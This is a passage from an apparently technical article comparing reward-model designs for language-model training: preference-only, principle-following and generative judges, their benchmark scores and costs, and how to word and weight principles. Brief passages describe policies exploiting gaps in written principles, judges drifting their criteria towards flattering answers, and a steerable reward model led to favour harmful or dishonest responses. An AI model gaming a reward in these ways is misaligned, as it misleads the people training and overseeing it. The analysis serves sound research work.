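Stronger Bradley-Terry baselines were also available. NVIDIA had trained other Bradley-Terry models from the same starting model on parts of the same preference data, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that some did better than the one trained on all of it. The model trained only on conversations in languages other than English scored 82.4 on RM-Bench, and the one trained on the English parts scored 73.7 on JudgeBench. These scores were higher than the principle-following model's with its fixed principle, but 1.2 and 2.6 points lower than its scores with chosen principles.

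This comparison somewhat favours Bradley-Terry, since it uses whichever model scored best on each benchmark. None of them matched the principle-following model on both. But the results show that a reward model can learn to put less weight on style without being given a principle. When the researchers made the wrong answer longer, the English model's success rate fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* reduced the correlations with length, tone and flattery to nearly zero by changing how a preference-only model trains.

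The advantage also depends on model size. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, the principle-following version led by only 1.1 points on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench, even with a principle chosen for each category. It scored slightly lower on safety, at 91.9 against 92.3. A small model may not interpret a principle accurately enough for it to help much.

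### What written reasoning adds

NVIDIA's principle-following GenRM scored higher than the scalar version on the two benchmarks that test correctness, with 86.2 on RM-Bench and 81.4 on JudgeBench. NVIDIA also trained a preference-only GenRM on the same prompts and responses, so there is a result for every combination of principles and reasoning.

| | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
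| Scalar, preference-only | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Scalar, principle-following | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| Generative, preference-only | 82.7 | 75.1 | 82.1 |
| Generative, principle-following | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

On RM-Bench and JudgeBench, adding reasoning to a preference-only model helped nearly as much as adding principles, and the combination did best. The comparison is rough because the two generative reward models started from different language models. The preference-only generative model also had to pick the better response in both orders of presentation on JudgeBench and PrincipleBench, while the others scored each response separately.

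Reasoning made the results worse on PrincipleBench. The principle-following GenRM scored 83.8, lower than every scalar model in the study, including those that are not given a principle. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model caused this. Models that reason before answering learn to do so on mathematics and coding problems where only correctness matters, so they may keep checking for errors when the principle is about something else.

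Some of the detailed results fit this explanation. The scalar version scored 100 on avoiding repetition and 94.9 on relevance, while the GenRM scored 82.1 and 79.7. But the GenRM was also worse on accuracy (84.0 against 89.4) and much worse on science and mathematics prompts (70.8 against 89.6), where a habit of looking for errors should have helped.

The two versions differ in other ways that could explain the result. The GenRM has 32 billion parameters, while the scalar version has 70 billion. The GenRM also reasons about each response separately and often assigns its verdict a probability close to 1. If it does this for two responses that it judges to pass, their scores may be almost the same, and a small random difference then decides the item. The scalar version's less extreme probabilities may preserve more of the difference between a good response and a slightly better one.

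Reasoning sometimes helps on this kind of task. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked general language models whether a response met a written criterion. The models were more accurate when they reasoned first. They were also more accurate when they judged one criterion at a time instead of a whole checklist.

### Position bias

GenRMs that compare responses side by side are also sensitive to the order of the responses. On JudgeBench, RewardAnything's accuracy was 77.1% when the better response came first and 65.1% when it came second. It was right in both orders on only 62.6% of the items, while on 14.5% it was right only when the better response came first, and on 2.5% only when it came second.

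RewardAnything's JudgeBench score of 62.6 is below even the Bradley-Terry model's 68.9, but the strict scoring rule accounts for the difference. Its average score over the two response orders is 71.1. Its judgments of quality were therefore reasonable, but they could change with the order of the responses.

During training, position bias rewards some responses for where they appear in the input. NVIDIA's GenRM for Nemotron 3 Super could have the same bias because it compares two responses at a time. The human labels are probably not the source, since the annotators' average preference in *HelpSteer3-Preference* was almost exactly neutral between the two positions. A developer who keeps the pairwise format can score each pair in both orders and average the results, which takes twice the compute.

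### Tests in which the principle decides the answer

The Bradley-Terry model isn't given the principle, yet it got 89.5% of PrincipleBench right. In most items, then, the response that breaks the principle must also be worse in general. For example, people usually like repetitive answers less, even without a principle against repetition. A better test would use pairs where general quality doesn't predict which response follows the principle.

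RABench separates the two kinds of model more clearly. In tests by Yu and colleagues, three preference-only scalar models scored between 63.0 and 71.4, while RewardAnything scored 81.9, close to GPT-4.1's 82.5. The researchers also trained a version of RewardAnything without principles, on otherwise similar data, and it scored only 67.4. Qwen3-8B, the model they started from, scored higher, at 71.3, when given the principles with no further training. Without written reasoning, RewardAnything scored 73.9.

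The 14.5-point drop without principles is better evidence than the comparison with other companies' models, because the model and the training method stayed the same. The absolute scores are less reliable because GPT-4.1 was one of the four models that produced the correct rankings, and RewardAnything learned from rankings by the same four. Part of RewardAnything's score may reflect agreement with those models' preferences.

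Newer benchmarks use longer and more specific criteria. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of responses in which the worse one often looks better because it is longer, better formatted or more confident. For each prompt, experts wrote between two and ten yes-or-no criteria without seeing the responses. The researchers tested the same language models with no criteria, with criteria the models wrote themselves and with the experts' criteria.

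| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Experts' criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Preference-only scalar models scored between 47.1 and 50.3, about the same as guessing, partly because the researchers looked for pairs with misleading surface features. The gain from the experts' criteria is stronger evidence because nothing else changed, and it was largest for safety. Gemini 3 Flash got 25.3% of the safety pairs right with its own criteria and 91.3% with the experts'. Its own criteria often rewarded completing the request, while the experts' criteria covered when to refuse. Even with only about 80 safety pairs, a 66-point difference is far too large to be chance.

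These results give more direct support than RM-Bench does to NVIDIA's reason for using principles on safety. They also show that the benefit depends on people knowing what they want. An expert who writes that a response must refuse has already made the difficult decision, and the judge only has to check whether the response refuses.

Even checking whether a response meets a single criterion is unreliable in difficult cases. RubricEval contains 3,486 such judgments, including a hard set of 1,452 on which four strong judges had disagreed. Guessing would score 50 on the hard set, where Pan and colleagues report 56.0 for GPT-4o, 55.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 72.3 for GPT-5.1, 83.0 for Gemini 3 Pro and 84.8 for o3. The o3 score is probably too high, because o3 helped decide the correct answers. Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507, from the same family as the model NVIDIA trained into Super's GenRM, scored 89.9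 on the easy set and 63.9 on the hard one. NVIDIA's further training may have improved on this, but the company has published no score on a benchmark of this kind.

The answer key has errors too. People who checked a sample of 160 items agreed with it 85% of the time, so differences between the best judges mean little.

Two other benchmarks from 2026 address narrower gaps. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces PointRubric, which tests a model's judgments of single criteria and combines them into a weighted score, as a training program would. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes Personalized RewardBench, in which the two responses are similar in general quality and differ only in how well they meet a particular user's criteria. Identity questions raise much the same problem, because two answers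 to "Are you ChatGPT?" can be equally fluent. None of the benchmarks described here tests identity.

### Do the trained policies improve?

A reward model is useful only if it improves the policy it trains. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B once with their principle-following GenRM and once with the Bradley-Terry model. The GenRM judged each response by a principle taken from the human comments on that prompt. The policy was not given these principles.

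On Arena Hard v2, a set of 500 difficult questions mostly about coding and mathematics, the policy scored 44.0 before training. Training raised the score to 47.5 with the Bradley-Terry model and 55.6 with the GenRM, an 8.1-point gap that is well outside the margins of error of under 2 points. On WildBench, which uses more than 1,000 varied prompts from real users, the score rose from 67.6 to 70.3 with the GenRM and fell to 67.4 with the Bradley-Terry model. On MT-Bench, all three versions scored within 0.12 points of each other.

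This experiment changed two things at once, because the GenRM follows principles and reasons in writing, while the Bradley-Terry model does neither. The researchers could have separated the effects with two more runs on Qwen3-32B, one with the principle-following scalar model and one with a preference-only GenRM, but they didn't do either.

In an appendix to their paper, they partly answer this question by using the principle-following scalar model to train a different policy, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Its MT-Bench score rose from 8.29 to 9.17, its WildBench score from 52.5 to 59.2, and its Arena Hard v2 score from 5.7 to 11.9. A principle-following reward model can therefore improve a policy substantially without writing out any reasoning.

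The appendix has no Bradley-Terry run to compare this with, but NVIDIA had trained the same policy with Bradley-Terry models a few months earlier. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that the model trained on English data raised the policy's MT-Bench score to 9.24 and its WildBench score to 60.0, both slightly higher than the results with principles. The two studies report the same starting scores and used the same judges, though the training details may differ. On this evidence, principles without reasoning gave no advantage in general quality, and much of the 8-point lead on Arena Hard v2 may come from the GenRM's reasoning.

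Wang and colleagues attribute the stronger results with the GenRM to reasoning. However, they compare the Llama policy's final score of 11.9 with the Qwen policy's 55.6, and most of that gap existed before training.

These results also show that benchmark scores are a poor guide to which reward model will train the best policy. The principle-following scalar model beat the English Bradley-Terry model on RM-Bench, 83.6 to 79.9, but the policy it trained was no better. Of the three preference-only models NVIDIA tried on the Llama policy, the multilingual one had the highest RM-Bench score but produced the weakest policy. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) reports a similar result for reward models that use written criteria. The most accurate pairwise model tested produced a policy that followed exact instructions less well than its starting point.

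MT-Bench, WildBench and Arena Hard all measure general quality, so they can't show whether principles help with the specific behaviour a developer asks for. Yu and colleagues ran a small test of this. They trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 prompts, using either RewardAnything with one detailed safety principle or a preference-only scalar model as the reward model. The principle-trained policy refused slightly fewer harmless requests and offered more alternatives when it did refuse. Here too, the principle-following reward model writes out its reasoning, so the test has the same confound as NVIDIA's.

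### Cost

Following a principle adds almost no compute by itself. The principle-following scalar model took no longer to train than the Bradley-Terry model, which needed 30 node-hours. Reasoning adds far more, raising the time per item from under 0.1 seconds to more than 10 seconds.

In the Qwen3-32B experiment, each batch had 128 prompts with four responses each, or 512 responses in total. Judging them one at a time would take the scalar model less than a minute and the GenRM at least 85 minutes. Developers run many judgments in parallel, but they still pay for the computing time.

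A reward model that checks each principle separately needs five passes for five principles, which takes little compute for a scalar model but a lot for a GenRM. Averaging 32 judgments raised the preference-only GenRM's JudgeBench score from 75.1 to 78.6, but used 32 times the compute of a single judgment.

In 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference* called GenRMs much less practical than scalar models for RLHF because they take more compute. NVIDIA has since used GenRMs for Nemotron 3 Nano, Super and Ultra, so it evidently decided that the better judgments were worth the extra compute.

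### Control and legibility

More than 6,400 annotators worked on NVIDIA's preference dataset of about 40,000 comparisons. A narrow change to what a preference-only model rewards would need far fewer annotators, but it would still require new comparisons and another round of training. With a principle-following model, the same change requires only editing a sentence in the written principles.

Reward models can also get this flexibility from examples instead of written principles. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that takes example comparisons as input along with the responses it has to judge. Examples may suit qualities that are easier to show than to describe, such as a company's tone. In one test, the researchers reversed the labels on safety and helpfulness benchmarks, so that the more harmful or dishonest response counted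 as better. The model followed the reversed examples up to 89% of the time, while ordinary reward models couldn't adapt at all. The test also shows that this flexibility is risky, because someone could use it to make a reward model favour harmful or dishonest responses.

A written principle makes the reward easier to inspect. If a policy starts to give curt answers, a developer can check whether a principle asks for brevity, whereas a Bradley-Terry score doesn't show which criterion to check. A GenRM also shows its reasoning, which can expose a mistake even when the principle is right. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a criterion required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge wrote that one response failed this requirement, then chose that response because it explained the problem better. A person reading the judgment can see that the judge treated a requirement as optional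 and can change the judging instruction. Such explanations have limits, since a judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons.

### Preferences that nobody wrote down

A written principle is limited to what its author thought of. Annotators choosing between two responses judge them as a whole, including qualities they would struggle to name, and a preference-only model can learn some of these. On PrincipleBench, the Bradley-Terry model scored slightly higher than the principle-following model on accuracy (91.5 against 89.4) and on meeting every requirement (90.7 against 90.0), even though it was given no written criteria.

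Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash was less accurate when the list of criteria was too short. It chose correctly 75.4% of the time with two of the experts' criteria per prompt and 85.3% with eight. Having a language model write the list doesn't solve the problem, because the five methods they tested recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria, and more than half of the criteria those methods produced matched none of the experts'.

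In training, the policy can exploit a gap in the principles. If the only principle on identity questions is to name Nemotron 3 Super and NVIDIA, "Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA." satisfies it as well as a friendly full sentence. A general preference model would give the curt answer a lower score. A developer can get a similar effect by adding a principle about general helpfulness, but then has to decide how much weight to give each principle.

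### Choosing a reward model

For everyday chat, a preference-only scalar model is a reasonable choice if the developer has comparisons on similar prompts. Good chat responses have too many qualities to list, and the policy results show no clear benefit from principles alone. A preference-only model is also a sensible default at around 8 billion parameters, since reward models of that size gained little from principles in NVIDIA's tests. The developer should check it on pairs where the wrong answer is longer, because preference-only models fail most often on those.

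A principle-following model is the better choice when the right answer depends on a fact or policy missing from the preference data, and identity is the clearest case. Checking whether a response names the right developer takes little reasoning, so the scalar version may well be enough, and it costs about a hundredth as much to run as the GenRM. No benchmark covers identity, so the developer should first label a few hundred identity answers and measure how often the reward model judges them correctly.

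A GenRM is worth the extra compute when judging a response requires reasoning, as with mathematics, code or a request whose harm depends on the details. It may not be worth it for clear safety cases. On RM-Bench's safety items, the principle-following GenRM scored 95.5 and the scalar version scored 96.9.

Many developers will want to use both kinds of reward model. GRPO compares each response only with other responses to the same prompt, so a training program can send identity prompts to a principle-following model and cooking questions to a Bradley-Terry model without putting their scores on the same scale. Safety prompts are harder to divide this way, because a good answer to a borderline request has to be both safe and useful. For these, the developer can give a GenRM a safety principle, a helpfulness principle and an instruction on which takes priority.

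## Choosing and wording the principles

### Who writes the principles

The developer usually writes the principles. NVIDIA wrote its own identity criterion because only NVIDIA could decide what its model should call itself. Some companies publish long documents about how their models should behave in general. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude has few firm rules and mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour it describes. OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company has revised several times since 2024, ranks instructions by their source, so that OpenAI's own rules override a business's instructions, which override a user's.

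A reward model can't easily use such a document as it stands. Someone first has to turn each passage into checks that apply to a single response, which involves further decisions. For example, one reader might turn a passage on respecting users' autonomy into "The response does not lecture the user about a legal personal choice", while another might write a different check.

Developers can also ask the public. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes how the company and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. The sample was roughly representative of US adults by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an open-source platform for large online consultations, to vote on existing rules or add their own. According to *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues,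 2025), the researchers then selected statements based on the votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained a model on those principles.

The rewriting gives researchers a lot of influence over what the public is recorded as wanting. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes software for this step that turns many overlapping and conflicting views into candidate principles. Public input is useful for questions of value, such as how cautious a chatbot should be about medical advice, but it can't settle questions of fact, such as the model's name.

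A third approach infers principles from preferences that people have already expressed. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) looks for a list of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce the annotators' choices as closely as possible. If the model, using the list, picks the same response as the annotators in 720 of 1,000 pairs, the agreement is 72%. The algorithm has five steps:

1. A language model proposes principles that would explain the annotators' choices.
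2. An embedding model groups similar principles.
3. The program keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model tests how well each remaining principle predicts the choices.
5. The program discards the principles that did poorly.

A follow-up, *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), gives a prompt for the first step. The prompt labels one response as preferred and the other as rejected, and asks for distinct principles that explain the difference and would also apply in other cases.

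The resulting principles describe what annotators did, including habits a developer may not want to keep. If annotators tended to choose longer answers, the algorithm may return a principle favouring detail. *Inverse Constitutional AI* therefore presents the method as a way to discover annotators' biases. The inferred reasons are also guesses. Thorough answers tend to be long, so "choose the more thorough response" may predict the choices as well as "choose the longer response". NVIDIA's RLBFF avoids some of this guesswork by taking principles from annotators' written comments. A developer could run the inverse method on an existing safety dataset to find the principles its labels reflect, then edit them by hand.

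### Principles written by the reward model

A reward model can also write its own principles for each prompt. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, DeepSeek-GRM, which was trained at the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The researchers first tested whether principles helped untrained judges. The test items included Chat Hard, a set of difficult chat comparisons from RewardBench, and IFEval items, which test whether a response follows exact instructions. GPT-4o wrote principles for each item and scored the responses by them, four times per item, and the researchers kept the principles that led to the correct verdict. GPT-4o and Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, then judged the items without principles, with principles they wrote themselves, and with the principles the researchers had kept.

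| Judge and test | No principles | Its own principles | Filtered principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B, Chat Hard | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B, IFEval | 56.1 | 55.8 | 57.3 |
| GPT-4o, Chat Hard | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o, IFEval | 56.0 | 55.6 | 57.5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that self-written principles barely help, while filtered ones help significantly. The claim about self-written principles holds in three of the four rows, where scores fell slightly. But Gemma's score on Chat Hard rose by 4.9 points with its own principles, then by a further 4.0 with the filtered ones.

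The gains from filtering are also hard to reproduce in practice, because the researchers chose the principles using the correct answers, which a developer scoring new responses doesn't have. Gemma also had the advantage of filtered principles written by GPT-4o, a much better judge on Chat Hard. The test shows that some principles lead to better verdicts than others, but not that a model can tell in advance which ones will.

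DeepSeek-GRM's training has two stages meant to teach this skill. In the first, a language model made several attempts at judging the responses to each prompt, each time writing principles, a critique and scores from 1 to 10. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the attempts that gave the known best response the highest score, leaving out prompts on which every attempt succeeded. For some prompts they also told the model which response was best, but it then sometimes cut its critique short, particularly on reasoning tasks. This was one reason they added the second stage.

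The second stage uses GRPO. An attempt earns 1 if it gives the best response a higher score than all the others and −1 if it doesn't. Nobody labels the principles themselves. Training reinforces whichever principles appear in attempts that score the best response highest.

DeepSeek-GRM can score new responses several times, using different principles each time, and add up the scores. Suppose two responses get 7 and 7 in the first attempt, 8 and 6 in the second, and 6 and 6 in the third. Their totals are 21 and 19, so the first response ranks higher even though they tied in two of the three attempts. A second reward model can remove poor attempts before the scores are added.

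Later comparisons suggest that writing principles doesn't by itself make a reward model accurate. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score across five benchmarks of 65.2 for the 16-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-GRM and 76.5 for an 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model.

Principles that the reward model writes itself don't help with identity, because the model still lacks the fact it needs. They can also fall far short of experts' criteria on safety, as the RubricBench results showed.

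### Criteria that drift towards the answer

DeepSeek-GRM reads the responses before it writes its principles. *Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, argues that this order causes "principle drift", in which the judge adjusts its standards to suit the response it has just read.

A judge that writes its criteria after reading a response may choose ones that favour that response. Suppose a user asks for a short poem about autumn. The judge might read a long, ornate poem, write "uses rich imagery" as a criterion and score it highly, then read four plain lines, write "is economical" and score those highly too. The scores don't show which poem better meets the request, and a policy can learn to write showy answers that lead the judge to choose flattering criteria.

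The remedy is to write the criteria from the question alone. *IP-GRM for Creative Writing*, the project's page, expresses this as two steps:

P(P | Q), then P(J, r | Q, P, R)

The reward model first writes principles P from the question Q, then reads the response R and produces a judgment J and a score r. The principles therefore can't contain information about the response beyond what the question implies. According to *Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards*, policies trained this way learned more stably, were harder to fool and gave better answers on creative writing, safety and reasoning tasks.

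Liu and Wang measured the criteria themselves. Their reward model, ReVeR, writes its criteria from the user's instruction alone. They compared these criteria with the experts' criteria in RubricBench and with those of Rubric-ARM, a larger model that learned to write criteria from contrasts between preferred and rejected responses. The F1 score combines the share of a model's criteria that match an expert's with the share of the experts' criteria that the model recovers.

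| Criteria compared with experts' (F1) | Chat | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric-ARM | 23.6 | 34.9 |
| ReVeR | 32.1 | 46.3 |
| ReVeR after reinforcement learning | 27.0 | 38.1 |

ReVeR did better on both sets, but the two models also differ in size, training data and the model they learned from, so the order of writing may not explain the whole gap. Even ReVeR recovered only 31% of the experts' criteria on chat prompts.

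The last row of the table shows that training on preferences can undo some of the benefit. Liu and Wang rewarded ReVeR's criteria whenever the criteria led the judge to the preferred response. ReVeR's average accuracy on preference benchmarks rose from 68.1 to 69.1, but its agreement with the experts fell. General qualities such as accuracy replaced explicit requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish.

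This happened because a tie earned no reward. If both responses are in Spanish, the Spanish requirement can't separate them, so training favours some other criterion. During reinforcement learning, however, a policy may start answering in English, and then the missing Spanish requirement matters. A criterion that every current response satisfies, including one about identity, still helps guard against later changes.

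If the developer fixes a principle in advance, its wording can't change, but the reward model can still interpret it more generously for an impressive answer. This is one reason to test the reward model on pairs of responses that differ only in the relevant quality.

### General and specific principles

In 2023, Anthropic's *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* tested how well models could learn from a single, very general principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The researchers had already used lists of written principles to discourage particular traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. The largest dialogue models generalised from the single principle and became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power. According to Kyrychenko and colleagues, specific principles still gave better control over fine details of behaviour.

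The experiment is old, and current models probably interpret general principles better than those of 2023. But a general principle still leaves it to the judge whether a response should explain how lock picking works. A developer who has already settled that question should write the answer down. General principles are more useful as a fallback for cases nobody foresaw.

Specific principles can fail on prompts they were not written for. "The response should state that it has no access to real-time data" works for a question about today's weather, but it would penalise a correct answer to "What is 1+1?" The developer can apply the principle only to suitable prompts or state in the principle when it applies.

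*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) shows how detailed such a principle can be. It has one on factual accuracy with four parts:

- a condition, which limits it to responses that make specific factual claims;
- the rule, which ranks any response with an invented detail or major error below one without;
- an example, in which the short answer "cocoa beans" beats a long essay that wrongly adds coconut oil to the main ingredients of chocolate;
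- a warning against rewarding a confident tone or elaborate detail that hides mistakes.

The condition and the example remove the ambiguity in a phrase like "factual accuracy". Similarly, Yu and colleagues found that RewardAnything gave better rewards when a principle set out structured rules in order of priority.

### Positive and negative wording

Kyrychenko and colleagues ran the most direct test of wording. They collected 495 rules from Anthropic's constitution, public consultations and psychology, and reduced them to 185. A language model rewrote each rule first as "The assistant should ..." and then as "Choose the response that ...". The researchers checked the results by hand and found that 88.5% needed no correction. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, then applied each principle to 1,800 pairs of responses for which human choices were available, making 333,000 judgments.

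On average, the principles led to the same choice as people 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Principles that described what a response should do ("is most reliable") matched human choices better than those that described what it should avoid ("is least unreliable"), with an odds ratio of 1.27. If a negative principle matched human choices 55% of the time, a similar positive one would match them about 61% of the time. Principles about lasting traits did slightly worse than principles about behaviour, with an odds ratio of 0.95, or a difference of about one percentage point.

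These figures measure agreement with people's overall preferences, which isn't always what a developer wants from a principle. A rule against financial advice matched people's preferences only 51.3% of the time, probably mostly because few of the conversations were about money. "Choose the response that provides the better answer" reached 68.5% on the conversations about helpfulness, but a developer learns nothing from writing such a general principle.

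The researchers then trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on preferences chosen according to Anthropic's principles. This time, negatively worded principles gave better results. Llama-3-8B compared each trained model's answers with the original model's, one principle at a time. For the version trained on all 58 principles, eight of the ten principles with the best results were negative, such as avoiding aggression (the trained model's answers were preferred 62.7% of the time), while eight of the ten with the worst results were positive, such as putting humanity first (24.7%).

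Wording is probably not the only cause. The successful negative principles tended to be concrete, while many of the unsuccessful positive ones were abstract. The worst result (23.3%) came from a negative principle on ethical sensitivity. Averaged over all 58 principles, the judge preferred the trained model's answer only 45.5% of the time, so the training had not made the model follow most of them better. The training also used no separate reward model, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning with a GenRM.

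Both experiments are compatible with wording a principle as an action a judge can observe. "The response declines to give the synthesis steps and offers safety information" is easier to check than "The response is ethical" or "The response is not irresponsible". A plain prohibition is fine when a violation is easy to recognise.

The second version, trained on only 15 of the 58 principles, did about as well as the first. The researchers chose the 15 by removing near-duplicates and keeping principles with stable, strong statistical links to others. This version resisted 67.9% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), compared with 58.0% for the version trained on all 58. It also refused slightly fewer harmless requests but did slightly worse at rejecting misuse (68.8% against 70.0%). A long list therefore isn't necessarily safer than a short one, which also gives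 developers less text to review.

Some requirements are better checked by a program. In an example from Liu and Wang, a user asks for an answer that contains the letter p at least 15 times. One response contains 16 and the other 13. ReVeR and Rubric-ARM both wrote the correct criterion, but Rubric-ARM's judge chose the wrong response in all six trials, three with the responses in each order. Better wording would not have helped, because the criterion was already clear. ReVeR's judge ran a short program to count the letters and chose the right response all six times.

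### One set of principles for all prompts, or one per prompt

A fixed principle is easy to review and applies the same standard to every prompt on the topic. This suits identity, where the right answer doesn't depend on how the user asks. NVIDIA's identity data uses nearly the same criteria throughout, and mainly the required response language changes.

Open-ended requests are harder to cover this way. A criterion for a wedding speech is of little use for a bug report, and "the response is helpful" suits both without giving much guidance on either. Here a language model can write criteria for each prompt. ReVeR's writes about five on average and is to keep a criterion only if it passes all of these tests:

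- it follows from the instruction or the type of task;
- good responses of quite different kinds could satisfy it;
- it would still be useful for responses nobody has seen yet;
- it captures a condition of success or failure;
- it doesn't repeat another criterion.

The second test is easy to overlook. The criterion "The speech opens with a joke about how the couple met" may describe an excellent speech, but it would penalise equally good speeches that open differently.

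With GRPO, the reward model also needs to judge every response to a prompt by the same criteria. If it judged one response by "is concise" and another by "is thorough", the difference in reward would partly reflect the criteria. *IP-GRM for Creative Writing* avoids this by writing the principles once per prompt and reusing them for every sampled response. With 16 responses per prompt, this adds one set of principles for every 16 judgments, which takes little extra compute.

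The best number of principles depends on the task. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one GenRM to judge by a broad range of principles and another to work out its own solution first and then judge by only a few. Compared with an ordinary GenRM, the broad version gained 1.1 points on tasks that depend on people's preferences and lost 2.0 on tasks with a correct answer. The version that solved the task first gained 0.6 points on tasks with a correct answer and lost 2.3 on preference tasks. On a mathematics question, principles such as "friendly tone" and "clear layout" may only make the judge more likely to miss an error.

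A developer can combine the two approaches by writing fixed principles for policy and having a model add criteria for each request. People can't read every generated criterion, so the fixed principles need to take priority when the two conflict.

### Combining several principles

The simplest way to combine principles is a weighted average. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a judge that marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0). The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all criteria.

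Suppose naming the right model has a weight of 3, and friendliness and clarity have a weight of 1 each. A curt but true answer gets 3/5, and a friendly, clear answer that wrongly names ChatGPT gets 2/5. If the developer adds two more criteria about style, also with a weight of 1 each, the false answer can get 4/7 while the curt one gets 3/7. The added criteria make style count for more than truth, even though nobody decided that it should.

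ReVeR prevents this by separating hard rules from graded principles. The judge gives each hard rule 0 or 1 and each graded principle a score from 0 to 100:

reward = number of hard rules met + (average principle score ÷ 101)

The second term is always below 1, so better style can't make up for a broken hard rule. If naming the right model is the only hard rule, a true answer with an average principle score of 40 gets 1.40, and a false answer with a score of 95 gets 0.94. The graded principles determine the ranking among responses that meet the same number of hard rules.

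The formula still counts all hard rules equally. A response that breaks a safety rule but meets two formatting rules scores higher than one that meets the safety rule but breaks both formatting rules. A developer should reserve hard rules for requirements of similar importance, or rank the hard rules by importance.

### NVIDIA's two judging instructions

NVIDIA's GenRMs decide how to combine the criteria, guided by the judging instruction. In the training data for Nemotron 3 Super, the instruction is to evaluate both responses by "ONLY these criteria" and not to introduce new ones. With several criteria, the GenRM considers each and then makes an overall judgment. The later instruction, from the weather example in NVIDIA's model card for the Ultra GenRM, is to judge "EACH criterion individually first", and it no longer bans other criteria.

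The difference matters when an answer meets the criterion but is otherwise poor. Suppose a user writes, "Are you ChatGPT? I need help with a cover letter", and the only criterion is that the response names Nemotron 3 Super or NVIDIA. There are three possible answers:

- The curt answer is "I'm Nemotron 3 Super, from NVIDIA." It ignores the letter.
- The full answer gives the same name, offers to help and asks what the job is.
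- The false answer is "Yes, I'm ChatGPT", followed by the same offer and question.

| Comparison | "ONLY these criteria" | Each criterion, then an overall judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Curt against false | The curt answer wins | The curt answer wins on the criterion and probably overall |
| Curt against full | Both meet the criterion, so nothing in the instruction separates them | Both meet the criterion, but the GenRM may prefer the full answer overall |

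The first instruction doesn't settle whether the curt or the full answer is better. Since NVIDIA's ranking doesn't allow ties, something irrelevant, such as the order of the responses, may decide which one ranks higher. Over many comparisons, training doesn't consistently push the policy towards helping with the letter.

The later instruction allows such a push but doesn't require it. A GenRM could also interpret "overall" as covering only the listed criterion, in which case the two answers would tie again. If it does consider general quality, it might also prefer the false answer to the curt one, because an offer of help could count for more than the wrong name. The strict wording protects the criterion better, but the looser wording lets the GenRM consider qualities the developer forgot to list.

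A developer can get most of both benefits by keeping the strict wording of the identity criterion, adding a second criterion such as "The response addresses every request in the user's message", and stating that the identity criterion takes priority. The full answer then scores higher than the curt one, which still scores higher than the false one.

Judging each criterion first helps only if those verdicts are sound. A GenRM may settle on a response early and then produce verdicts that support the choice. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this in reward models that write their own criteria. Training on the final verdict alone raised the accuracy of final verdicts from 72.75% to 74.93% but lowered the accuracy of verdicts on single criteria from 58.62% to 54.28%.

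Their solution uses a second model that is given the prompt, both responses and one criterion, but not the other criteria or the final verdict. During training, the GenRM gets an extra reward when its verdict on a criterion matches this model's. This reward and guidance from reference criteria together raised accuracy to 65.75% on single criteria and 76.68% on final verdicts. Chen and colleagues also allow a tie on any criterion, so the GenRM doesn't have to favour one response when it finds no difference.

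A developer who can't retrain the GenRM can approximate this by sending each criterion in a separate request and combining the scores with a formula. Because the extra requests take more compute, this may be worth doing only for the few principles that matter most.

### Testing a draft principle

In the first test, which needs no reward model, two people who didn't write the principle apply it separately to about 50 real responses, including borderline ones. If each approves about half, they would agree on about 25 by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. If they agree on 45, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, which is good. If they agree on only 35, kappa is 0.4, and the wording needs work.

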